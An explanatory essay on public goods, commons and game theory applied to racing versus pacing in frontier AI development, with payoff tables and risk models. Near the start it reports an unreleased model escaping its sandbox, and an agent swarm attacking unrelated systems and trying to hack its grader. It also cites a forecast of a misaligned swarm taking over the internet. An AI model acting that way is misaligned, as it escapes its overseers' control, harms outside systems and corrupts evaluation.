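# Global public goods and racing incentives in frontier AI development

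## The decision about pace and the ideas needed to analyse it

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A company or government doing this work sets its pace by choosing how much computing power to spend on making its systems more capable, how much to spend on making them safe, and how long to test before going on. Racing means developing capabilities as fast as one can, while pacing means developing them more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The choice matters to outsiders because everyone benefits from safety from a catastrophe (here, an outcome that kills most people or permanently ends human control of the future), but whoever slows down bears the losses from doing so. Economists study such mismatches in the theory of public goods and the commons. This theory may explain much of how fast companies and countries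 build AI, but its simplest versions leave out the private gains that arriving first can bring.

In November 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had to decide whether to begin pretraining its next frontier model that month as planned. Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a very large body of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved the start to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, puts the delay at six weeks or more and reports that over 100 technical employees are moving from teams that advance capabilities to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research on more capable successors, as Lotz (2026) reported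 in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, though earlier pauses did follow incidents. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described a pause of several weeks at Anthropic for similar reasons. Lotz notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at some disadvantage against their competitors.

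In the United States, companies make these decisions. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that developers control their own research schedules and release calendars. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* quotes no term limiting the pace of development, and President Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. But The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* lists several pressures on the firms: rival laboratories, planned share listings, and a White House that does not want to lose its lead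 over China.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two recent reasons for people at these companies to take catastrophe seriously. First, AI systems now do enough of the work of building their successors that progress has sped up sharply since the summer. Second, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with its task and tried to hack the program grading it. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. This is only a forecast. Researchers were already concerned in 2023, before these events. *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury 2026), a lecture from May, cites a survey that year by Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their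 median probability for human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Being good at building AI does not necessarily make them good at forecasting where it leads, but even a risk of a few per cent is large when the outcome allows no recovery.

### Externalities, public goods and common-pool resources

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decider. A factory owner who burns cheap coal saves money, while the neighbours breathe the smoke. The owner's private return, which is the owner's own gain, is then larger than the net gain to everyone, so an owner who considers only the private return will burn too much coal.

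The Australian Treasury lecture applies this to survival. It treats the probability of extinction as a function of two stocks: dangerous capability, *A*, which raises the probability, and defensive capacity, *D*, which lowers it. More powerful models add to *A*, while alignment research, evaluations and monitoring add to *D*. Whoever adds to *A* gains profit and strategic advantage, but much of the benefit of *D* goes to rivals and future generations. The marginal social benefit of *M*, the effort someone puts into reducing the risk, is therefore greater than the marginal private benefit, so people supply too little of it. The inequality doesn't show how large the shortfall is, and the case for slowing down depends on that.

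Speed has external benefits too. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and most of the patients would have no connection to the company that built it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Delay therefore deprives outsiders of benefits as well as sparing them risk, and anyone arguing for pacing has to show that the reduction in risk outweighs the lost benefits.

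Two properties of a good determine which problems externalities cause. A good is excludable if its owner can keep people from using it, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville (2021) explains that private and group interests are usually easy to align when a good is excludable and non-rivalrous, since its supply is not limited and sellers can restrict it to those who pay. A public good, such as protection from an asteroid, is neither excludable nor rivalrous. A common-pool resource, such as a fishing ground or a shared pasture, is also hard or impossible to keep people from using, but each use leaves less for others.

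Free-riding means enjoying a good while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose ten households live behind a river bank, and raising the bank by a metre costs 3 and is worth 1 to each household. Together they would gain 10 at a cost of 3. But a household that paid for the work alone would get back only 1, so each waits for another to do it. The Australian Treasury lecture calls the survival of the species a global public good for the same reason, because every country benefits if one country reduces the risk, but that country pays from its present budget.

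### Ten herders and a pasture

People contribute too little to a public good and take too much from a common-pool resource. The standard illustration of a common-pool resource is a shared pasture. Suppose ten herders share one. An extra cow earns its owner 1, but it eats grass that the other animals need, which costs each of the ten herders 0.2. The owner still gains 0.8, but the other nine lose 1.8 between them, so the group as a whole loses 1.

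A herder is 0.8 better off adding a cow than holding back, whatever the others do. If nobody else adds one, the herder gains 0.8 by adding one. If all nine others add one, the herder loses 1 by joining in and 1.8 by holding back. All ten therefore add a cow, and each ends up 1 worse off than if none had. This can happen even when the herders are intelligent and each can see the result coming.

More generally, suppose a cow earns its owner *b* and costs *n* herders *C* in total, shared equally. The owner wants the cow whenever *b* is greater than *C*/*n*, but the group wants it only when *b* is greater than *C*. When *b* is between those two values, the owner wants a cow that would leave the group worse off. This range widens as more herders share the damage, because the owner bears a smaller part of it. With a single herder the two values are equal, and with two herders and the numbers above,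 the owner breaks even.

An AI developer that cuts a month from testing is like the herder who adds a cow. The developer gains a month of sales and a longer lead, while any risk of catastrophe it adds falls on some eight billion people, of whom its owners and staff are a tiny part. If it reasoned as the herder does, it would ignore nearly all of the harm, and every developer would go too fast even if all of them would prefer a slower pace for everybody. Unlike an agreement among the ten herders, who are the only people harmed by their decisions, an agreement among AI companies would leave out most of the people at risk.

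The analogy may break down in two places. The first is that the herder may also be ruined. He bears only a tenth of the grazing damage, but he would bear the whole loss of his own life. Suppose, leaving the grass aside, that each extra cow brings a 1 per cent chance of a disease that kills all ten herders. A herder who values his own life at 300 has an expected loss of 3 from adding a cow that earns 1, so he holds back out of self-interest. If he values it at 50, his expected loss is 0.5 and he adds the cow, although the ten herders' combined expected loss is 5. There is an externality in both cases, but it changes his decision only in the second. So the fact that a catastrophe would harm everyone is not enough to show that developers will race. Whether they do depends on how large they think the risk is and how much they stand to gain.

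The other is that the first herder may win the whole pasture. An extra cow earns 1 whatever the neighbours do, but the gain from building the most capable AI may go mainly to whoever builds it first. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes President Trump saying of the contest with China that "you're probably not going to have a second place". TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that he had already rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up, while Beijing dismissed the calls for one as fearmongering. If he is right about the prize, a country that holds back gives up far more than one cow's earnings and may let a rival it fears take the pasture. If several developers can do well side by side, the ordinary commons is the better model.

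### Payoff tables and two games

Game theory is the natural tool when the result of a choice depends on what a rival does. A payoff table for two players has a row for each of the first player's choices and a column for each of the second's. Each cell gives the first player's payoff and then the second's, and higher is better. For the pasture, suppose two herders each earn 2 from their present animals. An extra cow now earns its owner 3 but costs the pair 4, or 2 each.

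| | Second herder holds back | Second herder adds a cow |
|---|---|---|
| **First herder holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First herder adds a cow** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other player's choice. The first herder does best by adding a cow whether the second holds back (3 against 2) or adds one too (1 against 0). A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing course alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this table is the cell where both herders add a cow. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and both herders would prefer the cell where both hold back.

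This game is a prisoner's dilemma because each player most prefers to defect while the other cooperates (3), then mutual cooperation (2), then mutual defection (1), and least prefers to cooperate while the other defects (0). Any other payoffs in the same order would also make it a prisoner's dilemma.

A stag hunt reverses the order of the top two payoffs. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together. Either can catch hares alone, but each catches fewer if both hunt hares.

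| | Second hunter goes for the stag | Second hunter goes for hares |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter goes for the stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **First hunter goes for hares** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation now comes first (3), followed by defecting against a cooperator (2), mutual defection (1) and cooperating alone (0). Each hunter does best by matching the partner's choice, so there are two Nash equilibria, one in which both go for the stag and a worse one in which both go for hares. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If *q* is the probability that the partner goes for the stag, going for it yields 3*q* on average and going for hares yields 1 + *q*, so the stag is the better choice only when *q* is above one half. Two hunters who both want the stag can still end up with hares because neither trusts the other enough.

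The two games need different remedies. Hunters need assurance, and a reliable way to see what the other is doing may be enough. Amodei's proposal that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, with access like an employee's, would provide something like this, and he calls it the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable. Herders in a prisoner's dilemma could still add cows even if they saw everything the other did, so their payoffs have to change. In the table above, any fine greater than 1 for adding a cow makes holding back the best response whatever the other herder does. Inspection matters there too, but as a means of enforcing the fine.

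Payoffs include everything a player cares about, not only money. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible practices have helped Anthropic recruit people, and that other companies then copied those practices. If so, holding back alone may hurt a company less than its lost sales suggest, and a six-week delay by one developer does not rule out that its rivals face one of the two games.

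It is hard to tell whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally. That pressure fits either game, because cooperating alone is the worst outcome in both tables. Promises to slow down if others do also fit either game, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma gains when a rival believes such a promise. The games differ in how a developer would act if it were certain that its rivals had slowed. Fear of its own ruin would incline it to slow too, as in a stag hunt, while a large enough prize for arriving first would tempt it to pull ahead, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

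## Which parts of AI safety are public goods and which are commons

Whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends partly on what each would supply by being careful, and "AI safety" covers several goods with different properties. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) consider how useful the idea of a public good is for AI, and compare four international documents from 2024 that use the term differently. Leading AI scientists who met in Venice used it for safety measures and ways of verifying them. The signatories of the Manhattan Declaration used it for scientific knowledge about AI, and a Chinese report used it for the ability to govern AI. A United Nations advisory body included all of these and added the infrastructure that poorer countries need.

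### The argument that people supply too little

The philosopher Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described the reduction of existential risk, the probability of a catastrophe, as a global public good. The market may therefore supply too little of it, Bostrom concluded. In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A lower existential risk benefits everyone, and nobody can keep others from benefiting.
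2. Whoever lowers the risk bears the cost.
3. People, companies and governments weigh that cost against their own benefit alone.
4. So they stop while further reductions would still be worth more to everyone than they cost.

The claim about benefits is the most secure. One person's survival takes nothing from another's, and a country that prevents a catastrophe can't prevent it only for its own citizens. A shelter is an exception, since it might preserve the species while its owner decides who gets in.

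The claim about costs is true less often. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer and easier to sell, so its developer recovers some of the cost of making it reliable.

A provider may also benefit enough to pay the whole cost itself. If one of the ten households behind the river bank owned a mill and would gain 4 from the first metre, it would pay the full 3 alone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may be in this position with AI safety, and use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for such providers. But if a second metre also cost 3 and was worth 2 to the mill owner and 1 to each of the others, the owner wouldn't build it, even though it would be worth 11 to the ten households together. A rich and frightened country might likewise pay for a lot of safety and still stop too early.

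Future generations widen the gap. Bostrom points out that counting their welfare multiplies the harm of a catastrophe by a factor that depends on the discount rate applied to future benefits. Future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages, as the Australian Treasury lecture puts it, so they cannot pay anyone alive today to protect them. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom added that even a world state would capture only the benefit to people already living. A perfect treaty between all of today's governments would therefore still leave out the benefit to future generations.

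Ethicists disagree about how much the loss of future generations matters. On the total view, the loss from extinction includes the value of all the good lives that would have followed. On a strict person-affecting view, nobody is harmed by never coming into existence, so extinction harms only the people alive at the time. The argument that AI safety is undersupplied holds on either view, because free-riding among the eight billion people alive today is enough to cause a shortfall.

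The public-goods argument applies to low risk but not necessarily to slow development. Anomaly (2009), in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of the economist Scott Barrett's 2007 book of the same name, objects to Barrett's claim that global bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement are public goods. Anomaly argues that the concept is appealing because it picks out results that everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral views, and that many people may not want those bans. Nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, but a slower pace is more like the bans. A patient waiting for a cure may regard it as a harm, and someone who thinks the risk is negligible will see no benefit to offset the delay.

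### Classifying the items

An excludable but non-rivalrous good, like a subscription journal, is a club good. Adding club goods makes four types, which together cover what people call AI safety.

| Item | Can anyone keep others from it? | Does each use leave less? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published alignment research | No | No | Public good |
| A secret safety method | Yes | No | Club good |
| The lower risk that results from a developer's restraint | No | No | Public good |
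| A published incident report | No | No | Public good |
| A limited tolerance for total risk | Only by enforcing the limit | Yes | Common-pool resource |
| Chips and researchers for safety work | Yes | Yes | Private good |

Published research is the standard example of a public good, because any developer can read a paper without using it up. But Blomquist and colleagues note that safety work also needs computing power, funding and specialised talent, all of which are excludable and rivalrous. A small laboratory may therefore gain little from a free method that takes ten thousand chips to run.

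An AI company may gain by sharing a secret safety method with its rivals, because their systems could kill its staff too, whereas a company with an ordinary trade secret, such as a soft-drink recipe, loses by giving it away. The AI company has a reason to keep the method secret only if it also improves the company's products or speeds up its testing. Secrecy limits who can use the method but not who is protected when the company uses it, because making that company's models safer makes everyone a little safer.

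A developer that exercises restraint gives up private goods (sales and perhaps a lead) to supply a public good. A developer that publishes an incident report gives up less, mainly suffering embarrassment and losing some customers, while competitors learn from the mistake without giving up anything. If developers share reports only among themselves, the reports become a club good and outsiders get no warning. Requiring every developer to report would remove much of the disadvantage of being candid.

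The world's tolerance for risk is the item most like a common pasture. Suppose governments would accept a yearly risk of 1 per cent from all AI projects together and would shut the projects down above that. If each project adds 0.2 percentage points, five projects use up the allowance, and a sixth developer can start only if another stops. The allowance is therefore rivalrous, and without licences it is hard to keep anyone from using it. But it exists only if someone enforces the limit. Without enforcement, a sixth project affects the other five developers only as it affects everyone else on Earth, by making them less safe.

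### Whether "tragedy of the commons" is the right label

What happens on the herders' pasture is usually called the "tragedy of the commons". One objection to applying the phrase to existential risk is that protection from catastrophe resembles a lighthouse, whose beam every ship can use without dimming it. Defenders of the phrase answer that the shared resource is risky behaviour, because the more one developer engages in it, the less room is left for the others. That is the allowance just described, and the answer works to the extent that there is some limit on total risky behaviour.

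For a single decision, public goods and commons can be described with the same payoffs. A villager who pays 1 towards a well that is worth 0.2 to each of ten villagers is 0.8 worse off, while the other nine are 1.8 better off between them. A herder who holds back a cow faces the same payoffs. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, therefore puts overgrazing, bank runs, arms races and AI development into one class. Its five conditions do not include rivalry: several independent actors, choices that harm others, a higher payoff from defecting whatever the others do, a result that everyone likes less than mutual cooperation, and difficulty of enforcement.

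A large gain from success does not remove the incentive to free-ride, because people have to decide before they know whether their effort will succeed. Someone who prevents extinction does come out ahead, since he survives however many others free-rode, whereas a herder who alone holds back ends up worse off even if he improves the grass. But consider the decision beforehand. A herder who values his life at 300 might be able to pay 1 to reduce, by 0.1 percentage points, the chance of a disease that would kill him and nine others like him. If the payment turns out to save him, he is 299 better off. Before he knows, its expected value to him is only 0.3, so he keeps his money, although the payment would be worth 3 to the ten herders together.

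The more serious weakness is the condition that defecting is always the better choice, which does not hold in a stag hunt. Dasdan treats this condition as met for AI and observes that voluntary pauses do not happen. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused or delayed frontier training. Those pauses were short and may have served the companies' own interests, but if they did, racing was not always the best choice. "Tragedy" fairly describes one possible outcome, but calling the situation itself a tragedy assumes that developers would keep racing even if others slowed.

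Commons and public goods also seem to need different remedies. People commonly protect a shared pasture by giving it an owner or a council that limits entry, and a regulator could similarly limit large training runs by licensing them. Research needs funding instead, and limiting access to it once published would be wasteful because another reader adds no cost.

### Sum, best shot and weakest link

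The type of good does not settle how one contribution combines with another. Economists had usually assumed that contributions simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out two other rules. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the amounts that *n* members of a community provide and *X* is the amount they all enjoy, the three rules are:

- **Summation:** *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
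- **Weakest link:** *X* = the smallest of the *x*'s
- **Best shot:** *X* = the largest of the *x*'s

Suppose three developers contribute 1, 2 and 6 units. The community gets 9 units under summation, 1 under the weakest-link rule and 6 under the best-shot rule. If the developer giving 6 gives one more, the community gets one more unit under summation and best shot, but nothing more under weakest link. If the developer giving 1 gives one more, the community gets one more unit under summation and weakest link, but nothing more under best shot.

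Hirshleifer showed that undersupply is considerably smaller under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and worse under the best-shot rule. Suppose a group has ten identical members. Under summation, one member's payment of 1 might give each of the ten a benefit of 0.2. The group gains 2 in total, but the payer gets back only 0.2 and so refuses. Under the weakest-link rule, all ten must pay 1 each to raise the common level by one unit. The group should do this only if the unit is worth more than 1 to each member, in which case each is willing to pay as long as the others do. Nobody can free-ride, because a member who gives less lowers the level for himself too. But the members still face the hunters' problem, since each must trust the others to do their part.

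When members want different amounts, the one who wants least sets the level, as Hirshleifer (1985) showed in a correction to an earlier paper. Some undersupply then returns, because the others may want a higher level but cannot reach it by contributing more themselves.

Under best shot, only the largest contribution counts, so at most one member has a reason to pay. Suppose a discovery costs 5 and is worth 4 to each of ten developers. It is worth 40 to them together, but none will fund it alone because each would spend more than it gained. If the discovery were worth 8 to each, any one of them would gain 3 by paying for it alone but 8 if another paid. They may all wait for one another, or several may unknowingly pay for the same discovery.

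Barrett applied similar categories to relations between countries. In Anomaly's account, diverting an asteroid with a missile takes a single best effort, slowing climate change takes the combined effort of many countries, and eradicating polio takes every country. Even a country as small as Monaco could undo the eradication by harbouring polio, though its emissions hardly affect the climate. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduces a fuller version of Barrett's scheme, with a separate category of mutual restraint for goods that depend on countries *not* doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons.

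### Discovery and restraint

A safety discovery is close to a best-shot good. If one team finds a dependable way to check whether a model is deceiving its users, nine worse methods add little. AI Impacts classifies the technical problems of controlling a very capable AI as a single-best-effort good and expects that, without a race, some government would make a substantial attempt to solve them for its own sake. But AI Impacts assumed that governments would lead development, and companies now do. A company has fewer lives to protect and a smaller budget, so it may not find it worthwhile to fund the work alone, even where a large country would.

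A discovery also has to be adopted before it protects anyone, and adoption is closer to a weakest-link good, where overall protection depends on whoever does the least. Similarly, one laboratory can develop a vaccine, but eradication fails if one country doesn't use it. A safety method that slows training by a month may be free to copy and still go unused at the company where it matters most.

Restraint is close to a weakest-link public good when a single careless project could cause a catastrophe. In Bostrom's example, most countries ban a destructive form of nanotechnology, but the ban may bring little safety if a few less scrupulous countries continue. Only developers capable of building something that dangerous matter here. A company years behind the frontier is not a weak link even if it races, so an agreement might need only a handful of members rather than two hundred.

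The rule is only approximate. Suppose ten developers each run an independent 1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe in a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. If nine of them stop, the total falls to 1 per cent, so their restraint removes most of the risk even though the tenth continues, which is closer to summation. But if the danger comes almost entirely from whoever reaches some level of capability first, the nine achieve little by stopping if the tenth still gets there.

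Hirshleifer provides a formula for cases in between. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give each a weight, with larger weights for the smaller contributions:

*X* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The total level of a public good can be modeled by ranking contributions from smallest to largest, multiplying each by a weight, and adding the results. If every weight is 1, the total is a simple sum (summation). If the weights are 1, 0, 0 and so on, only the smallest contribution counts (weakest link). Between these cases, with restraint of 1, 2 and 6 from three developers and weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the total is 3.5. One more unit from the least restrained developer raises it to 4.5, while one more from the most restrained raises it only to 3.75. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call goods of this kind "weaker-link" and find them common in international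 affairs. If restraint in AI is a weaker-link good, a cautious company does some good by slowing alone, but does more by persuading the least restrained company to slow by the same amount.

Safety discoveries and mutual restraint need different remedies. In Barrett's scheme, as AI Impacts reproduces it, countries seeking a single best effort may have to agree on what to do and who pays, but enforcement is not normally difficult. For safety discoveries, this suggests publicly funding a few well-equipped teams to work on the hardest problems and distributing their findings for free. Mutual restraint needs no financing but is difficult to enforce, and more research money will not make a developer wait.

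### Lessons from climate, nuclear safety and health

Blomquist and colleagues use all three of these patterns. They compare common standards for assessing AI safety with the regulation of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. Regulating CFCs required wide participation by the countries that made and used them. Blomquist and colleagues warn that without wide participation in AI standards, developers may move to places with looser rules.

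The ozone case may make cooperation on AI look easier than it is. According to Anomaly, Barrett attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to its design, which imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out once enough others had joined. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases applied only to the 38 wealthiest countries and let more than 150 others free-ride. Anomaly replies that the treaties differed partly because CFCs had cheap and effective substitutes and fossil fuels did not. A frontier developer asked to slow down has no cheap substitute for a more capable model, so adopting Montreal's sanctions would reproduce only part of what made the protocol work.

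The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island led to better safety inside the United States before it contributed to international standards, and aviation and food safety also developed from local beginnings. Blomquist and colleagues infer from these cases that national and regional rules for AI could become the building blocks of global ones. This path depends on accidents that leave people able to learn from them. Bostrom argues that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because the first error would leave no chance to learn from it. The two positions are compatible if small failures give warning of large ones. The pauses that followed security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that they sometimes do, but a government that waits for a serious AI accident before acting is betting that the first one will be survivable.

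Disease surveillance is the model for monitoring AI. A disease can start anywhere and cross borders, so surveillance is only as good as its worst-covered region. The study therefore recommends basic safety capacity wherever people develop or deploy AI. It also cites the undersupply of medical equipment during COVID-19 and the unequal distribution of vaccines, which left many people waiting for vaccines that already existed.

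Blomquist and colleagues give equal attention to where the public-good frame misleads. Treating safety as everyone's responsibility may let the few companies and states that create most of the risk avoid theirs. The frame may also discourage private investment, since a company that expects to have to share its safety advances has less reason to fund them. Poorer countries may object that uniform safety rules hold back their development and are imposed by the countries that caused the problem, as many did about limits on emissions. Climate negotiators responded to that objection with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which countries share a goal but take on different burdens.

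Safety work is hardest to classify when it also improves capability. Developers can share some of it, such as incident procedures, access controls and tools for detecting harmful content, without making rivals' models much stronger. Other work, including much alignment research and methods for supervising systems on tasks that people cannot check, may also make models more capable. When it does, publishing it provides a public good but also speeds up the race, as publishing capability findings does. Calling the work "safety" doesn't show which effect is larger. A company can also use that label to advertise what is mainly a gain in capability, a practice known as safety-washing.

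The study proposes a research agenda and does not measure how companies or governments respond, so its comparisons are best read as hypotheses. They are most useful for individual parts of the problem, because no past case combines a hard scientific discovery, restraint by a few rivals and the possibility of an unrecoverable error.

### A shared risk and an unshared prize

In the classic argument, someone who lowers the risk loses only what they spend on lowering it. A developer in a race who does so may also let a rival finish first and take the benefits. AI Impacts sees this as central to the problem between governments. In its account, leaders may try to keep the benefits of a very capable AI for their own country, other countries will see that as a threat, and the fear of coming second leads governments to put speed before safety.

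A simple game shows how much a prize for arriving first can change developers' incentives. Suppose a pause costs a developer 1 and lowers the risk by an amount worth 2 to itself and 2 to its only rival. Without a prize, each gains 1 by pausing whatever the other does, so both pause. With a prize of 4 for arriving first, developers that move at the same pace each have an even chance of winning it, worth 2, and a developer that races while the other pauses wins it for certain.

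| | Second developer pauses | Second developer races |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer pauses** | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
| **First developer races** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

The pause provides the same safety and requires the same sacrifice as before, but racing is now each developer's best response whether the other pauses (6 against 5) or races (2 against 1). Two developers that would have paused out of self-interest are now in a prisoner's dilemma, because each gives up half the prize by pausing alone and gains half by racing alone. The outcome depends on the size of the private prize. If it were below 2, half of it would be less than the net gain of 1 from pausing, and both developers would still pause.

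The incentive to pause also depends on who receives the benefit. If the two developers could agree to split the 4 equally whoever arrived first, neither would gain anything extra from speed, and each would again gain 1 by pausing. AI Impacts proposes something similar for countries, a treaty and a taboo that would require safety measures and spread the benefits across humanity. But the loser would have to trust the winner to share the benefits when the winner least needed anyone's goodwill.

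## What slowing down is worth to the world, a country and a company

In the game above, a pause lowered the risk by an amount worth 2 to each developer. A real developer or government isn't given that number. It has to judge whether a pause would lower the risk at all, and then how much the reduction would be worth to it. That value differs enormously between the world, a large country and a single company.

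### When delay lowers the risk

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished state risks from step risks, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains. State risks, such as an asteroid strike, accumulate for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable state. Step risks come from a single event, such as creating the first AI far more capable than people, and do not grow with waiting. The economist Li Gan applies the distinction to AI development in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. State hazard is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, and step hazard is the danger of each advance to a more capable one.

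Suppose a developer will build four more generations of a model. Creating each one carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, and each month the models are in use adds 0.1 per cent. If a generation takes three months, the four steps add 8 per cent and the twelve months add 1.2, for a total of about 9.2 per cent. If a generation takes six months, the risk from the months doubles to 2.4 per cent and the total rises to 10.4. The slower pace would lower the total if the developer used the extra year to cut the risk of each step by more than 15 per cent, to below 1.7 per cent. At 1.5 per cent per step, for example, the total would be 8.4 per cent.

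Gan derives a condition for when a short pause is worth taking. Let *A* be the hazard still ahead, added up over the rest of development, *m* the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* the hazard of keeping the present model in use for that month. The pause lowers the risk when

*mA* > *w*

The numbers in Gan's main scenario come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The scenario supposes that AI has just learned to automate software engineering, and that 18 months of full-speed work would then produce AI better than top experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. That probability corresponds to an *A* of 1.386, because a total hazard of *H* gives a probability of 1 − *e*^(−*H*). At the start, *m* is 0.086 and *w* is 0.002, so a month's pause removes 0.119 of hazard and adds 0.002. From month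 15.9, a pause does more harm than good, because the model in use is already dangerous and little hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce.

A 12-month pause at the start of this scenario is assumed to cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan took the 40 per cent from the AI Futures Project's judgement of what strict regulation could achieve, and set the productivity of safety research to match it. Nobody has measured that productivity. If safety research achieves nothing, holding capability research to 7.7 per cent of computing power, instead of the usual 50, raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points. A year's pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the developer then passes more quickly through the levels at which having a model is most dangerous. This result depends on the assumption that a hurried advance is no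 more dangerous than a slow one.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the most general argument for speed. If hazard depends only on the level of technology, the total risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. Faster progress lowers this total by shortening the time at every level. If progress stops permanently at a level where the hazard is above zero, a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. They imagine a shock that sends the world back to 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this were repeated enough times, one standoff would end in catastrophe. They also expect richer societies to give up more consumption for safety, so that hazard first rises with technology and then falls, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

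They find no such general result for step hazard, which they call transition risk. Suppose the hazard at any moment is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ. Going twice as fast halves the time each step takes, so the risk of each step is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the risk. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk, perhaps because people have less time to notice what went wrong with the last step before taking the next.

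The 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* states in its abstract that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business readers, concludes from the paper that slowing technological progress usually makes disaster more likely. But it also quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth adds transition risk when hazard rises more than proportionally with the speed of growth. The growth rate that minimises risk may therefore be positive but well below the present rate.

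The argument also assumes that all technologies speed up together, while a race in AI speeds up only one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample in which dangerous technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*, where *t* is time, and safety measures that develop independently of it divide the hazard by (1 + *t*)². If *k* is 0.5, the total hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 per cent. If *k* is 1.5, the total hazard grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain. An AI race fits this example if the institutions and methods needed for safety develop at their own pace.

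A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that if risk is low now and the peak ahead is high, stopping may be safer than continuing. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, stopping for ever would not be safer, but stopping for a while could be, so their argument is strong against a permanent halt but weak against a short pause that people use well. In one of their examples the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, so a year's pause adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk and is worthwhile if it reduces later risk by more than that.

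### The world

A planner who cared about everyone would weigh the risk of AI against the benefits it could bring. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), the planner chooses how many years to use advanced AI. The paper assumes that consumption grows by 10 per cent a year while AI is in use, compared with the usual 2 per cent in the United States, and that each year of use carries a 1 per cent risk of human extinction.

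The answer depends on how much people value extra consumption when they already have a lot. Jones uses a standard utility function, in which *c* is consumption and γ measures how quickly its extra value falls:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or *ū* + log *c* when γ = 1

The constant *ū* makes life better than death, which has a utility of zero. Jones sets it so that a year of life in the United States today is worth six times a year's consumption, or about $250,000 against $40,000. One more year of AI adds 10 per cent to consumption but brings a 1 per cent chance of losing lives worth six times consumption, which is an expected loss of 6 per cent of consumption. The gain is larger, so the planner begins using AI. As people grow richer, their lives become more valuable to them. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then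 equals the gain.

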